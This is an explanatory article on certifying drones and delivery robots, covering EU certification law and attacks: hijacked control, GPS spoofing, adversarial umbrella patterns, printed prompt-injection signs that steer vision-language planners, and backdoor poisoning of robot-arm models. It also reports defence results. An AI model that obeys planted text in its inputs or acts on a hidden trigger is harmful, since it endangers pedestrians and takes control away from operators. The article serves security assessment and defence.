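# Security Certification of Drones, Delivery Robots and Other AI-Driven Devices

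## Autonomous devices and what a security certificate says about them

An autonomous device is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves, with little or no live human control. Delivery drones, pavement robots and self-driving cars are familiar examples. Security certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, or the way a company works, meets stated security requirements. Regulators and standards bodies wrote most of today's schemes for connected gadgets, ordinary cars or aircraft, whose behaviour engineers can specify in full. Part of an autonomous device's behaviour, however, comes from training on data.

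Autonomous devices are already in commercial use. Starship Technologies reports in *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* that it has more than 3,000 pavement robots at over 300 locations in eight countries. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reports that Deliveroo chose London's Canary Wharf for its first UK robots in October 2026, with Leeds, Nottingham and other towns to follow. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 47 experts, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration forecast of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, about triple the present number.

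A parcel drone flies several kilometres from a depot to a customer's garden, beyond its operator's sight, so the operator relies entirely on what the drone transmits. A pavement robot, a wheeled box about the size of a picnic cooler, carries a meal at walking pace and crosses roads on the way. If their motors stop, the robot blocks the pavement, but the drone falls on whatever is below.

### From sensor to motor

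Sheh, Geappen and Harriss distinguish automation from autonomy in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, a paper largely from the US standards agency NIST. Automated machines follow predefined instructions and can depart from them only in simple ways, such as halting at an obstacle. Autonomous machines choose their actions based on what they sense and compute. The drone and the robot are each partly automated and partly autonomous.

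An autonomous device's work starts with its sensors. Starship Technologies' *Videos about Starship Robots* lists twelve cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors on the robot, which combines camera images with satellite positioning to work out where it is. According to the company's own account in The Robot Report, Starship leaves out lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to keep deliveries cheap. A drone also needs satellite positioning, and it may carry a receiver for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast.

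A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, then identifies objects in the images, such as pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs. This is the most common learned component. It has to run on whatever computer a cheap, battery-powered machine can carry, which rules out the most powerful graphics processors.

Planning software picks a path around those objects. Programmers traditionally wrote the navigation rules by hand. Serve Robotics, a US operator, has replaced its rules with a single learned policy that works from camera and lidar data. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's own results, which show a third fewer interventions by human supervisors and speeds more than 50% higher in difficult, crowded places. The change makes the robot harder to inspect, because its navigation is now encoded in the numerical weights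 of a network instead of rules an assessor could read.

Small controllers finally convert the path into motor speeds. On a drone, sensing, planning and motor commands must all finish within milliseconds, and Butler and colleagues point out that even slight variation in the delay can destabilise flight. Learned software rarely has a guaranteed maximum running time, so a correct answer may arrive too late to use.

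An autonomous device contains several computers. Sheh and colleagues describe a main processor, perhaps a graphics processor for the AI, and separate controllers for the motors, battery and radios. Each runs software that a legitimate update or an attacker can change, and IT departments cannot manage them with the tools they use for office computers.

The rest of the system is outside the vehicle. A radio link carries commands to the vehicle and brings back video and position. A cloud service assigns orders and may also plan routes from weather and traffic data. A remote operator takes over when the software cannot handle a situation. According to Rojas, Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, says that they cover 99.2% of their distance unaided, or all but eight metres in every kilometre, and that one operator now supervises more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the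 start. Interventions tend to happen at crossings, building sites and sudden obstacles, where a wrong move can also hurt someone.

The operator's console can drive the robot, so an intruder could steer it through the same channel that operators use to rescue a stuck machine. The exposure grows with the size of the fleet. Butler and colleagues foresee one person supervising fifty delivery drones, and they warn that where several stations can command several drones, an attacker who intercepts one link could in theory compromise them all.

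Companies often summarise this arrangement as a number. In *Starship*, an interview published by Pulse 2.0, Starship's head of hardware engineering puts its robots at "Level 4 autonomy". The Society of Automotive Engineers drew up this scale, which runs from 0 to 5, for road vehicles. Sheh and colleagues consider such a level meaningless without a description of the task and the environment, so "Level 4" is a weak basis for any safety claim about a robot on a pavement. The level also has no bearing on security.

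### Safety and security

Safety means freedom from accidental harm, while security means protection against deliberate harm. Failures of the two can look the same from outside. In Los Angeles, one of Serve's robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Rojas reports the company's explanation that nobody had been steering the robot, and that software meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had put it in the man's path. That was a safety failure, but an intruder at the operator's console could have caused the same collision, and the man could not have told the difference. The two failures need different remedies, because better prediction would have prevented the accident but would not stop an intruder.

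Engineers also reason differently about safety and security. Safety work relies on estimates of how often a part fails and how often that failure coincides with danger. Butler and colleagues give the example of a perception system that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign 0.1% of the time, an error rate that would be acceptable in a film recommender but not in flight control. The 0.1% figure means much less against an attacker, because someone who knows which images cause the mistake can present one every time, for instance by putting small stickers on a sign.

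Definitions of cybersecurity differ in scope. The NIST definition that Sheh and colleagues adopt covers computers, communications and the information in them. The definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), known as the Cybersecurity Act, also covers users and "other persons affected by cyber threats", which would include a pedestrian in a robot's path.

A physical device needs both kinds of protection, and they can conflict. Extra authentication on a radio signal takes time, and Butler and colleagues report that operators resist security measures that slow flight control or shorten detection range. Some attackers may target a device only to reach the network it connects to, for example when a police drone's link to the dispatch system is the least protected way in.

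### How a device gets a certificate

ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance by an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC standard, divides the work into selection, determination, review, decision and attestation, followed by surveillance.

Suppose the maker of the pavement robot applies for a certificate. The scheme contains a list of requirements, one of which might be that only authorised operators can send driving commands. The selection step determines which model and software version the assessor will examine, and with which tests. If the maker submits only the robot, the certificate does not cover the operator's console or the cloud service, although either may be able to move the robot. Sheh and colleagues observe that vendors are sometimes unaware of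 what their suppliers have built in, so the maker may not know where all the AI is.

During determination, the assessor gathers evidence by reading design documents, inspecting the product and running tests, such as sending a driving command without valid credentials to see whether the robot obeys. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and the certification body decides whether to issue a certificate, which names the product and the requirements it was assessed against. Surveillance follows for as long as the certificate lasts. The European Union's Cybersecurity Act requires every scheme under it to set rules for monitoring compliance, for handling newly found vulnerabilities and for the maximum life of a certificate. A certificate holder who later discovers a relevant flaw must report it to the body that issued the certificate.

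### Who makes the statement, and about what

Assurance, meaning justified confidence backed by evidence, depends partly on who does the checking. In a self-declaration, the maker assesses its own product and states that it complies. The Eclipse Foundation, summarising the international vocabulary, calls this a first-party activity and reserves "certification" for the work of an impartial third party. A maker who issues a self-declaration under the Cybersecurity Act is still legally responsible for its truth.

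In third-party product certification, an outside assessor examines the robot itself. An audit of a company's processes covers how the company assesses risk, controls changes and responds to incidents, and the auditor might never inspect a robot. The bodies that carry out these audits have a separate standard, according to a table by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Product certification and process audits are easy to confuse because both can lead to a certificate.

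Butler and colleagues criticise the process approach, arguing that present rules prescribe development procedures instead of measurable security outcomes, so makers bear heavy costs and insecure systems can still pass. The criticism is partly fair, but it is hard to measure resistance to attacks that nobody has yet invented. A process audit can also examine how a company will treat next year's software, which a product test cannot. European policy is moving towards more certification of organisations. A 2026 proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act would let companies certify their overall cybersecurity posture, though certification would stay voluntary for now, according to Jones Day's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* (2026).

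Schemes also differ in how thoroughly the assessor examines a device. The current Act provides for three assurance levels, and a scheme should match the level to the risk of the intended use.

| Level | Risks in view | Minimum checks | Who issues the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documentation | An assessment body, or the maker itself if the scheme allows |
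| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Search for publicly known vulnerabilities; tests of the security functions | Normally an assessment body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks, plus penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in | A national authority, or an assessment body with its approval or delegation |

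Under the European Union's definition, a certificate's level indicates how thoroughly the assessor evaluated the product and "does not measure the security" of it, so "high" does not mean very secure. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, adds that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security.

Many developers of autonomous systems never take one through certification. In a 2025 survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 24% of 41 respondents had worked on a system that went through certification, and only 11% of those who answered a separate question had verified a system's security. The sample is small, and the 24% may be too high, because one of the standards respondents named was internal, and ISO does not count a company's check against its own standard as certification.

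### Why a learned component strains the procedure

The Cybersecurity Act sets minimum objectives for any product scheme: protect data from unauthorised access and alteration, restrict each user to permitted functions, keep logs, remove known vulnerabilities, and provide secure updates. An assessor could use these to check whether anyone can overwrite a robot's neural network. It is much less clear whether they cover an untouched network that misreads a doctored sign. Three further questions therefore matter for an autonomous device: whether the AI is intact, meaning that its model, training data and inputs are what they should be; what happens when it fails; and whether anyone can verify its behaviour.

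The ordinary procedure has most trouble with verification. If a robot must stop when an object comes within one metre, a programmer can write a few lines of code to meet that requirement. An assessor can read those lines, test at 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and trace any fault to its cause. A requirement that the robot recognise pedestrians is harder to verify. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the maker trains a network instead. The assessor then has only a very large set of weights and a score on some test images, with no lines of code to check against the requirement.

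Sheh and colleagues compare two machines that catch a ball. One calculates the ball's path from equations that include a term for gravity, while the other has learned from many throws. If both were moved to the Moon, an engineer could change the gravity term in the first machine. The second has no such term, so it would have to train again, and no one could be sure that no behavior learned on Earth remained.

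The same opacity makes retraining an incomplete fix for failures. If a vehicle misses certain objects on the road, its maker can retrain it on those cases, and it will probably do better on them. But the maker still does not know what else the vehicle misses, or whether the retraining has introduced new errors. Sheh and colleagues argue that popular tools that claim to explain a network's decisions are of limited help, because they offer an explanation that fits the observed outputs, and infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of outputs.

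Society licenses human drivers even though they may not be able to explain their decisions reliably either. Sheh and colleagues respond that society controls this risk by taking bad drivers off the road one at a time, whereas a fleet of robots running one model has, in effect, a single driver, so suspending its licence grounds the whole fleet. They accept that opaque AI sometimes outperforms more transparent systems, so refusing to certify it could mean keeping a machine that has more accidents. They leave open whether an organisation should deploy opaque AI if it lacks the resources for extensive testing and monitoring.

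The mismatch grows over time. Butler and colleagues describe certification as based on requirements and test suites fixed in advance, while developers keep retraining the models, and in theory each update requires a new certificate.

Developers can already produce conventional evidence for the parts of a device that don't use machine learning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies, including a fire-fighting drone whose developers used state machines (explicit models of every mode the drone can be in), simulation, and tests that the software conforms to the model. The open problems it lists for that drone are uncertain perception, assurance of the learned sensing, and approval to operate. Aviation's standard for machine learning, ED-324, was still a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, according to the reference list of *Agentic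 Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026).

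## How attackers can mislead a drone or robot that relies on AI

It is easier to judge a certificate against specific attacks than against "cyber risk" in general. The four cases in the table use the parcel drone and the pavement robot from the previous section. Two of them, the false position and the misleading sign, are sensor-level attacks, in which the attacker misleads the device through what its sensors pick up, without breaking into its computers.

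| Case | What the attacker needs | What fails | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | A login, a leaked password or an unprotected service, from anywhere | The management service or control link accepts a stranger's commands | The robot drives at people or into traffic; many devices may be affected at once |
| False position | A radio transmitter within range | The satellite receiver accepts imitation signals | The drone leaves its route and hits a building or enters closed airspace |
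| Misleading sign | A printed pattern or some written words in the camera's view | The AI misreads the scene, or obeys the words | The drone lands on an occupied roof; the robot drives on when it should stop |
| Altered model | Access to the training data or to the model file | The network has learned behaviour that its maker did not intend | The device works normally until a certain object appears, then does what the attacker chose |

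### Hijacked control

A cloud service that a company uses to control its robots has to check both who is logged in and which robots that person may command. Yarbo, a maker of yard robots, left out the second check. According to *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a vulnerability notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, any valid login was enough to send commands to any Yarbo robot in the world. Yarbo had also built a shared password into its app, but removing it would not have solved the problem, because an attacker with one stolen customer login could still have commanded every robot.

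Other makers have had comparable faults. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* describes how an owner came across a security flaw in the servers of the drone maker DJI. The flaw, which DJI has since fixed, gave access to the vacuums' movements, microphones and cameras. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a hidden access route in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone who found it could watch live video without logging in, and could take full control of any dog whose owner had kept the factory password. A later flaw made it possible to take over whole fleets of Unitree robots. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes, but in IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics,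 said the company had ignored earlier reports. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (bobdahacker, 2025) reports similar faults in Pudu Robotics' delivery robots, some of which carry medicine in hospitals.

A hijacked vacuum cleaner is mostly a privacy problem, but a larger machine can hurt someone. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which a researcher from the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid robot in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

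None of these attacks interfered with a learned component, so an attacker could control the robot even while its AI worked perfectly. The remedies are ordinary computer security measures, such as giving each device its own credentials and checking every command.

### False position

An attacker can spoof a satellite signal by sending a stronger imitation, which easily drowns out the real one because satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach a receiver. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports that receivers often treat the imitation as valid and notes a recent surge in such attacks on aircraft. Spoofing gives the drone a false position that looks correct, whereas jamming blocks the signal and leaves it without a position, so its software can at least detect the problem and may switch to a fallback.

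A drone with a false position flies to the wrong place even when its steering works correctly. If it is on course but its software calculates that it has drifted east, it steers west and leaves its route. A virtual fence meant to keep the drone away from an airport does not help if it relies on the same false position.

A sudden jump of a kilometre would look suspicious because the drone also carries motion sensors, so an attacker does better to shift the reported position gradually. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) measured how fast this shift can be in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The experimenters fed it false coordinates that moved slightly further from the true position every 30 position samples, and the autopilot's estimate followed. They could shift the estimate by 0.0003 degrees of latitude every three seconds,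 which is about 33 metres, or 11 metres per second. At that rate, a drone that could fly fast enough to "correct" the error would be more than 600 metres off its route after one minute.

However, the experiment fed the false values directly into the autopilot instead of transmitting them by radio. It therefore shows how the software treats a false position once the receiver has accepted it, but not how hard it is to make a particular drone's receiver accept one in flight. A pavement robot is probably less exposed than a drone, since it can compare its satellite position with camera images of the street.

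### Misleading signs

An object detector computes scores from the pixels in an image, and deliberate changes to a small part of the image can change those scores greatly. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use a computer to search for a pattern that has the desired effect, and then print it. Researchers call this a white-box attack, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only observe how the system responds.

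**Drones that follow a person.** *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses umbrellas printed with such patterns. A tracking drone draws a box around the person it follows and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The pattern makes the software shrink the box to a small patch of the umbrella. A smaller box normally means the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer, and a well-designed pattern shrinks the box again as the drone approaches.

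The team began with a drone it had built and four tracking networks that it knew in full. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone along the ground, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving forward until the box returned to its original size. The team reported a 100% success rate in bringing the drone within nine metres, the reach of a net gun, but several of the starting points were already inside that range. The results at half a metre, close enough for a collision, are more informative. Patterns built to keep shrinking the box brought the drone that close every time on the two networks for which the team tested them, while patterns without that feature never did.

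The team then flew three commercial drones whose software it could not inspect, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within nine metres in six flights and within six metres in three, and it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow a person at about two metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. With only ten flights per drone, a result of six in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern happened to resemble a standing person. Still, the team tested its attack on finished products in real flight, which most work in this area does not do.

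Some newer devices plan with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The model also reads any writing in view, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with words alone. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a drone that uses such a model to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The attacker puts a sign on the dangerous roof. A program chose the sign's wording and colours by trying many combinations on a set of images, without access to the model's inner workings.

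On still images that the program had not seen, the sign led OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the crowded roof 71% of the time, against 0% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose wrongly 52% of the time with the sign and 22% without one. The researchers also had a simulated drone fly the whole approach. It always landed on the clear roof without the sign, but went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it, even though the drone's height and angle and the lighting kept changing.

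The hardware test used a small robot car that was supposed to stop behind another vehicle. The printed sign was placed on or beside the obstacle, and the model chose a command based on photographs from the car's own camera. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. These percentages count wrong commands, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but told the car to go ahead because the sign suggested it was safe.

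The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked on GPT-4o 6% of the time, and well-chosen words in plain lettering worked 26% of the time. Well-chosen words in optimised colours worked 73% of the time. A conventional adversarial patch without words did much worse. It had to cover 64% of the image to succeed 40% of the time, but it was tested on a different model, so the comparison is loose.

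A larger test concerned a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different paper notes on the table, in three layouts and under three versions of the operator's command. They asked each of three models ten times per combination what the arm should do, but no arm moved in any trial. Including a harmless control note, that made 5,670 trials. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of attack trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The control note never had any effect. Because the ten repeats put the same question to a model set to minimal randomness, the evidence amounts to about 180 distinct situations per model, which is still a good number.

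Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from the operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini between 57% and 80% of the time, depending on the command. Surprisingly, some notes that never worked when the command only named a basket did work when the operator gave a fuller command that spelled out the sorting rule, because they replaced the rule.

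GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The difference between Qwen and the other two models also suggests that the weakness depends on how a developer trains a model, so a model that can read won't necessarily have it.

Patterns without words often lose much of their effect when printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide parked cars from an overhead camera, which would matter to a drone looking for a clear place to land. Strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, but a patch on the roof worked best in reality because the camera could see it more consistently. An assessor who tested only in simulation would have focused on the wrong placement.

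Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed patterns using only colours that they had measured from their own printer. Simulation predicted a success rate of about 12%. They detected no effect with real decals, but their test could only rule out rates above 13.3%, so the decals could be useless or could work as well as predicted. They also found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from laying any object of that size on the car, whatever was printed on it. Studies that don't control for this probably overstate the threat.

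Attackers can also use sound and vibration to disturb a drone's camera without changing the scene. Camera drones hold the camera steady in a motorised mount, and *Banshee* (2026) disrupted this stabilisation until the tracking software switched to a different target. Across bench and in-flight trials, the attack switched the target in 79.1% of cases on average and disabled the tracking in 95.5%. The in-flight trials tested the attack on the built-in tracker of a closed commercial drone. The experiments included attacks with and without physical contact, and environmental noise made the acoustic attack harder.

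### Defences against misleading signs

The simplest defences against written commands worked well in the sorting task. Samarakoon and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore any text in the scene, asking it in a second query to check its plan against the operator's command, and using software to paint over all writing before the model sees the picture. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

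| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Painting over text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Painting over all writing in the camera image is fine for a robot that sorts fruit, but it would make a pavement robot miss a "footpath closed" sign as well as an attacker's note. Misleading signs are hard to defend against because the device has to obey some of the writing it sees in the street and ignore the rest, and both reach it as pixels from the same camera.

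Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured how often AI models follow misleading instructions and how often they ignore helpful ones, using images with overlaid instructions for image-editing and household-robot tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 ignored nearly all the instructions, following none of the misleading ones and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. The team then split the work so that one model reads the text in the scene, another judges whether it is a legitimate warning, and a third makes the plan. With this method, all seven models tested followed 3.3% or less of the misleading instructions, and six followed at least 90% of the helpful ones. The seventh, DeepSeek's, followed 38%. Three model calls take longer than one, and the delay matters much more when a cyclist is approaching than when a drone is choosing a roof.

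Defences against patterns did less well in the umbrella study. Xie and colleagues tested three published methods that raise an alarm when a tracked object behaves inconsistently from one frame to the next. PercepGuard caught 61% of the original attacks but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. VOGUES still raised an alarm for 52% of the redesigned attacks, but also for 66% of harmless umbrellas, so a drone relying on it would often stop following people carrying ordinary umbrellas. The third method, VisionGuard, missed the attack at every setting.

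The redesign weakened the attack only slightly. A test that uses only attackers who do not know about the defence is therefore weak, and an assessor should ask whether anyone tried to get round it. Another approach is to have a simple monitor limit what the drone may do, such as how close it may come to a person, regardless of the tracker's output.

### Altered models

The umbrella and the sign undermine AI integrity by corrupting an input while the model is in use. An attacker can also corrupt the model beforehand, by secretly adding examples to its training data or by replacing the model file at a supplier or during an update. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which here means a learned response to a trigger, such as a particular object in view. The hidden access route in Unitree's robot dog was ordinary software, not a backdoor of this kind.

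Experiments on backdoors have mostly used robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In simulation, these attacks almost always succeed. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that its trigger, a small block of pixels, worked more than 95% of the time on four sets of tasks, and that the robot still completed over 95% of its tasks without the trigger.

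Tests on real arms give lower figures. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) used four simple tasks, such as placing a toy apple in a bowl, and trained the model on 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones for each. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. In 80 trials with the cup present, the arm put the cup on a plate, as the attacker intended, in 46 and failed at its proper task in 72. The arm also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the trigger may not have caused all 72 failures. The 46 is the better measure, since an arm is unlikely to put the wrong object neatly on the attacker's plate by accident. *AttackVLA* (2025) found similar results on another arm. Its backdoor, which made the arm put fried chicken in the wrong place, worked half the time, and the success rate on normal tasks was 60%.

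Both hardware results come from fixed robot arms at a table, so they do not show that a delivery robot would behave the same way. The nearest equivalent in a pavement robot is a learned navigation policy like the one Serve has adopted. If some of the training data for such a policy came from outside suppliers, two bad examples in two hundred would be hard to spot by eye.

Ordinary testing does not help much either, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost certainly never show it to the robot, and without it the robot performs as before. A digital signature on the model file detects a swap after release but not poisoned data, because the maker would be signing the poisoned model.

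### How likely these attacks are

An attacker may not need to mislead the AI. Someone who wants to stop a pavement robot can tip it over, and someone who wants its cargo can break the lid. The umbrella results partly support this point. The two drones that crashed were hovering about two metres from the person, close enough to knock down with a broom. The umbrella gives an attacker an advantage only against a drone at a distance, where it brought the Mini 4 Pro to within six metres in three of ten flights.

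Recorded incidents also mostly involve the simpler attacks. The faults in Yarbo's, DJI's and Unitree's systems were in products people had already bought, though researchers and a curious owner found them. Spoofing is already being used as a weapon. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania has detailed how Moscow steers Ukrainian drones onto allied soil. Interference without hostile intent may also be dangerous. According to Fox News' *NTSB report ties fatal air ambulance crash to GPS jamming exercise*, military jamming preceded a fatal crash in New Mexico, though investigators have not yet settled the cause. The evidence above for misleading signs and altered models comes from experiments.

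Records may undercount misleading signs because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, the attacker can take the sign down afterwards, leaving what looks like an ordinary AI mistake. That argument should not carry much weight, since it could excuse any amount of missing evidence. A better reason to take signs seriously is that they are easy to make. A patterned umbrella takes expertise, but a few words on a sheet of paper do not, at least against a device whose model reads and obeys them. A sign may also send a robot somewhere, whereas tipping it over only stops it. A thief might use a sign to make a drone land on their own roof.

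For a company running delivery robots today, hijacked control is the most urgent threat because a single fault can expose thousands of machines to an attacker on another continent. A misleading sign affects only the devices that pass it. Altered models are harder to rank because altering one is more difficult than using a stolen password, but every robot in a fleet usually runs the same model. One successful alteration would therefore reach all of them, and it could remain through months of normal deliveries.

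## Product security rules for connected devices and delivery robots

Separate credentials for each robot and a check on every command would prevent most hijackings, and European law will soon require such measures. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for almost any product that contains software and can connect to a device or network. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act's requirements are general because they also cover baby monitors, office software and factory machines. How well they fit a robot that steers by a neural network depends largely on how its maker interprets them.

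### Which devices the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) lists three conditions for a product to fall within the Act's scope. The product must consist of hardware or software, be made available on the EU market, and have an intended or foreseeable use that includes a data connection to a device or network. The FAQ includes machinery among its examples, and a pavement robot with a mobile data link clearly meets the first and third conditions.

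The second condition is less certain. The Act applies to products that a company supplies to others for distribution or use, so a company that builds its own robots and sells only deliveries could argue that it supplies no robots. The European Union's machine safety law, the *Machinery Regulation* (2023), avoids this problem because it counts companies that build machines for their own use as manufacturers.

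The Act does not cover cars and other vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules, which have their own security requirements. According to Sorena, a compliance vendor, a 2025 regulation also excludes most two-wheelers, three-wheelers and light four-wheelers. The Act would therefore not apply to a small delivery pod that drives on the road with that kind of approval, but it would apply to a slower robot that uses the pavement.

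The exclusion for aircraft is narrower, because it covers only products that have been certified under the EU's aviation regulation. *FAQ n.116445* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, divides drone operations by risk into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories. A separate EU regulation on drone products keeps drones in the open category, which has the lowest risk, out of the classic aeronautical compliance procedures. A shop-bought camera drone therefore has no aviation certificate that would exclude it, and on the Act's wording it has to comply. Whether a parcel drone in the specific category has to comply depends on whether its maker obtained a certificate.

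The Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. Jones Day (2026) describes it as more than 80 pages of examples, use cases and flowcharts. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities and assessment bodies that apply the Act are likely to follow it. The FAQ carries less weight because Commission staff wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's official position. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle borderline cases.

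The Act defines a product more broadly than many certification schemes do. It includes the product's "remote data processing", meaning remote computing that the maker designed or took responsibility for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A robot maker's dispatch service and operator console would normally count, so the maker cannot leave them out when declaring the robot secure.

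Cloud services that another company designs outside the maker's responsibility do not count as part of the product. If a robot sends its camera images to another company's vision-language model for planning, the software that makes the decisions may therefore fall outside the product. The maker must exercise due diligence over components from other companies, but it isn't obvious that a model running on someone else's servers is a component.

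### From risk assessment to CE mark

The maker begins with a cybersecurity risk assessment. The assessment covers the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, its operating environment, the assets to protect and how long people will probably use the product. The pavement robot operates on a public street, where strangers can touch it, follow it and put things in front of its cameras.

The maker then works through thirteen product requirements, which include selling the robot without known exploitable vulnerabilities, preventing unauthorised access, protecting data, commands, programs and settings against manipulation, and keeping essential functions available after an incident. Eight further duties cover how the maker handles flaws, such as keeping a list of the software components and providing an address for reporting problems. The maker must justify in writing any of the thirteen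 product requirements it leaves out. These apply only where the risk assessment makes them relevant, so much depends on the quality of that assessment.

The Act's assessment should help to limit the impact of incidents, including on the "health and safety of users", but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot is not its user. A careful maker would include pedestrians because the Act borrows the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition of cybersecurity, but a less careful one could cite the narrower phrase to leave them out.

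The product's class determines who checks the maker's work before sale.

| Class | Examples | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most products, including drones and delivery robots | The maker itself |
| Important, class I | Password managers, routers, operating systems, smart door locks, internet-connected toys that film or track location | The maker, if it fully applies recognised European standards or an equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
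| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a certification body if the Commission makes a European certificate mandatory |

A robot's class depends on the core function of the whole product, so containing a listed component such as an operating system does not move it up a class. As a result, a toy drone that connects to the internet and films could need an outside assessor, while a delivery robot that crosses roads does not.

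This is hard to reconcile with the Act's reasons for stricter treatment, which include the risk that a product's functions could damage users' health or safety "through direct manipulation". A hijacked robot fits that description at least as well as a talking toy. The Commission can add categories to the list without a new law, so it could correct this.

The maker of an unlisted product compiles technical documentation that describes the system's architecture and includes the risk assessment and test results. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and puts the CE mark on each robot. It has to keep the documents for at least ten years and give them to the authorities on request, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the robot goes on sale.

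Even when a maker declares its own product compliant, the authorities can order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. A maker can instead choose an outside examination, in which a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) studies the documentation and examines specimens of the product's critical parts.

### Consumer baselines in Europe and the United States

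ETSI EN 303 645 is an older European standard for consumer devices such as cameras, door locks and smart speakers. Its thirteen headings include a ban on universal default passwords, a way to report flaws, software updates, secure communication and input validation. It is more concrete than the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". A tester can find a shared password in minutes but has to use judgement to decide what level of cybersecurity is appropriate.

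The standard is concrete partly because it covers less. It is meant for consumer products, so it does not cover commercial delivery robots. It covers the device and its communication with cloud services, but not the security of those services. Its rule on validating input concerns data that arrives through user interfaces and networks, such as a command with an impossible value, and a check of this kind would not catch a misleading sign in a clear photograph.

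The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless devices. According to a 2026 notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency set up the framework in March 2024 and conditionally approved eleven organisations to administer the label, with the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 because of UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm. UL withdrew in December 2025.

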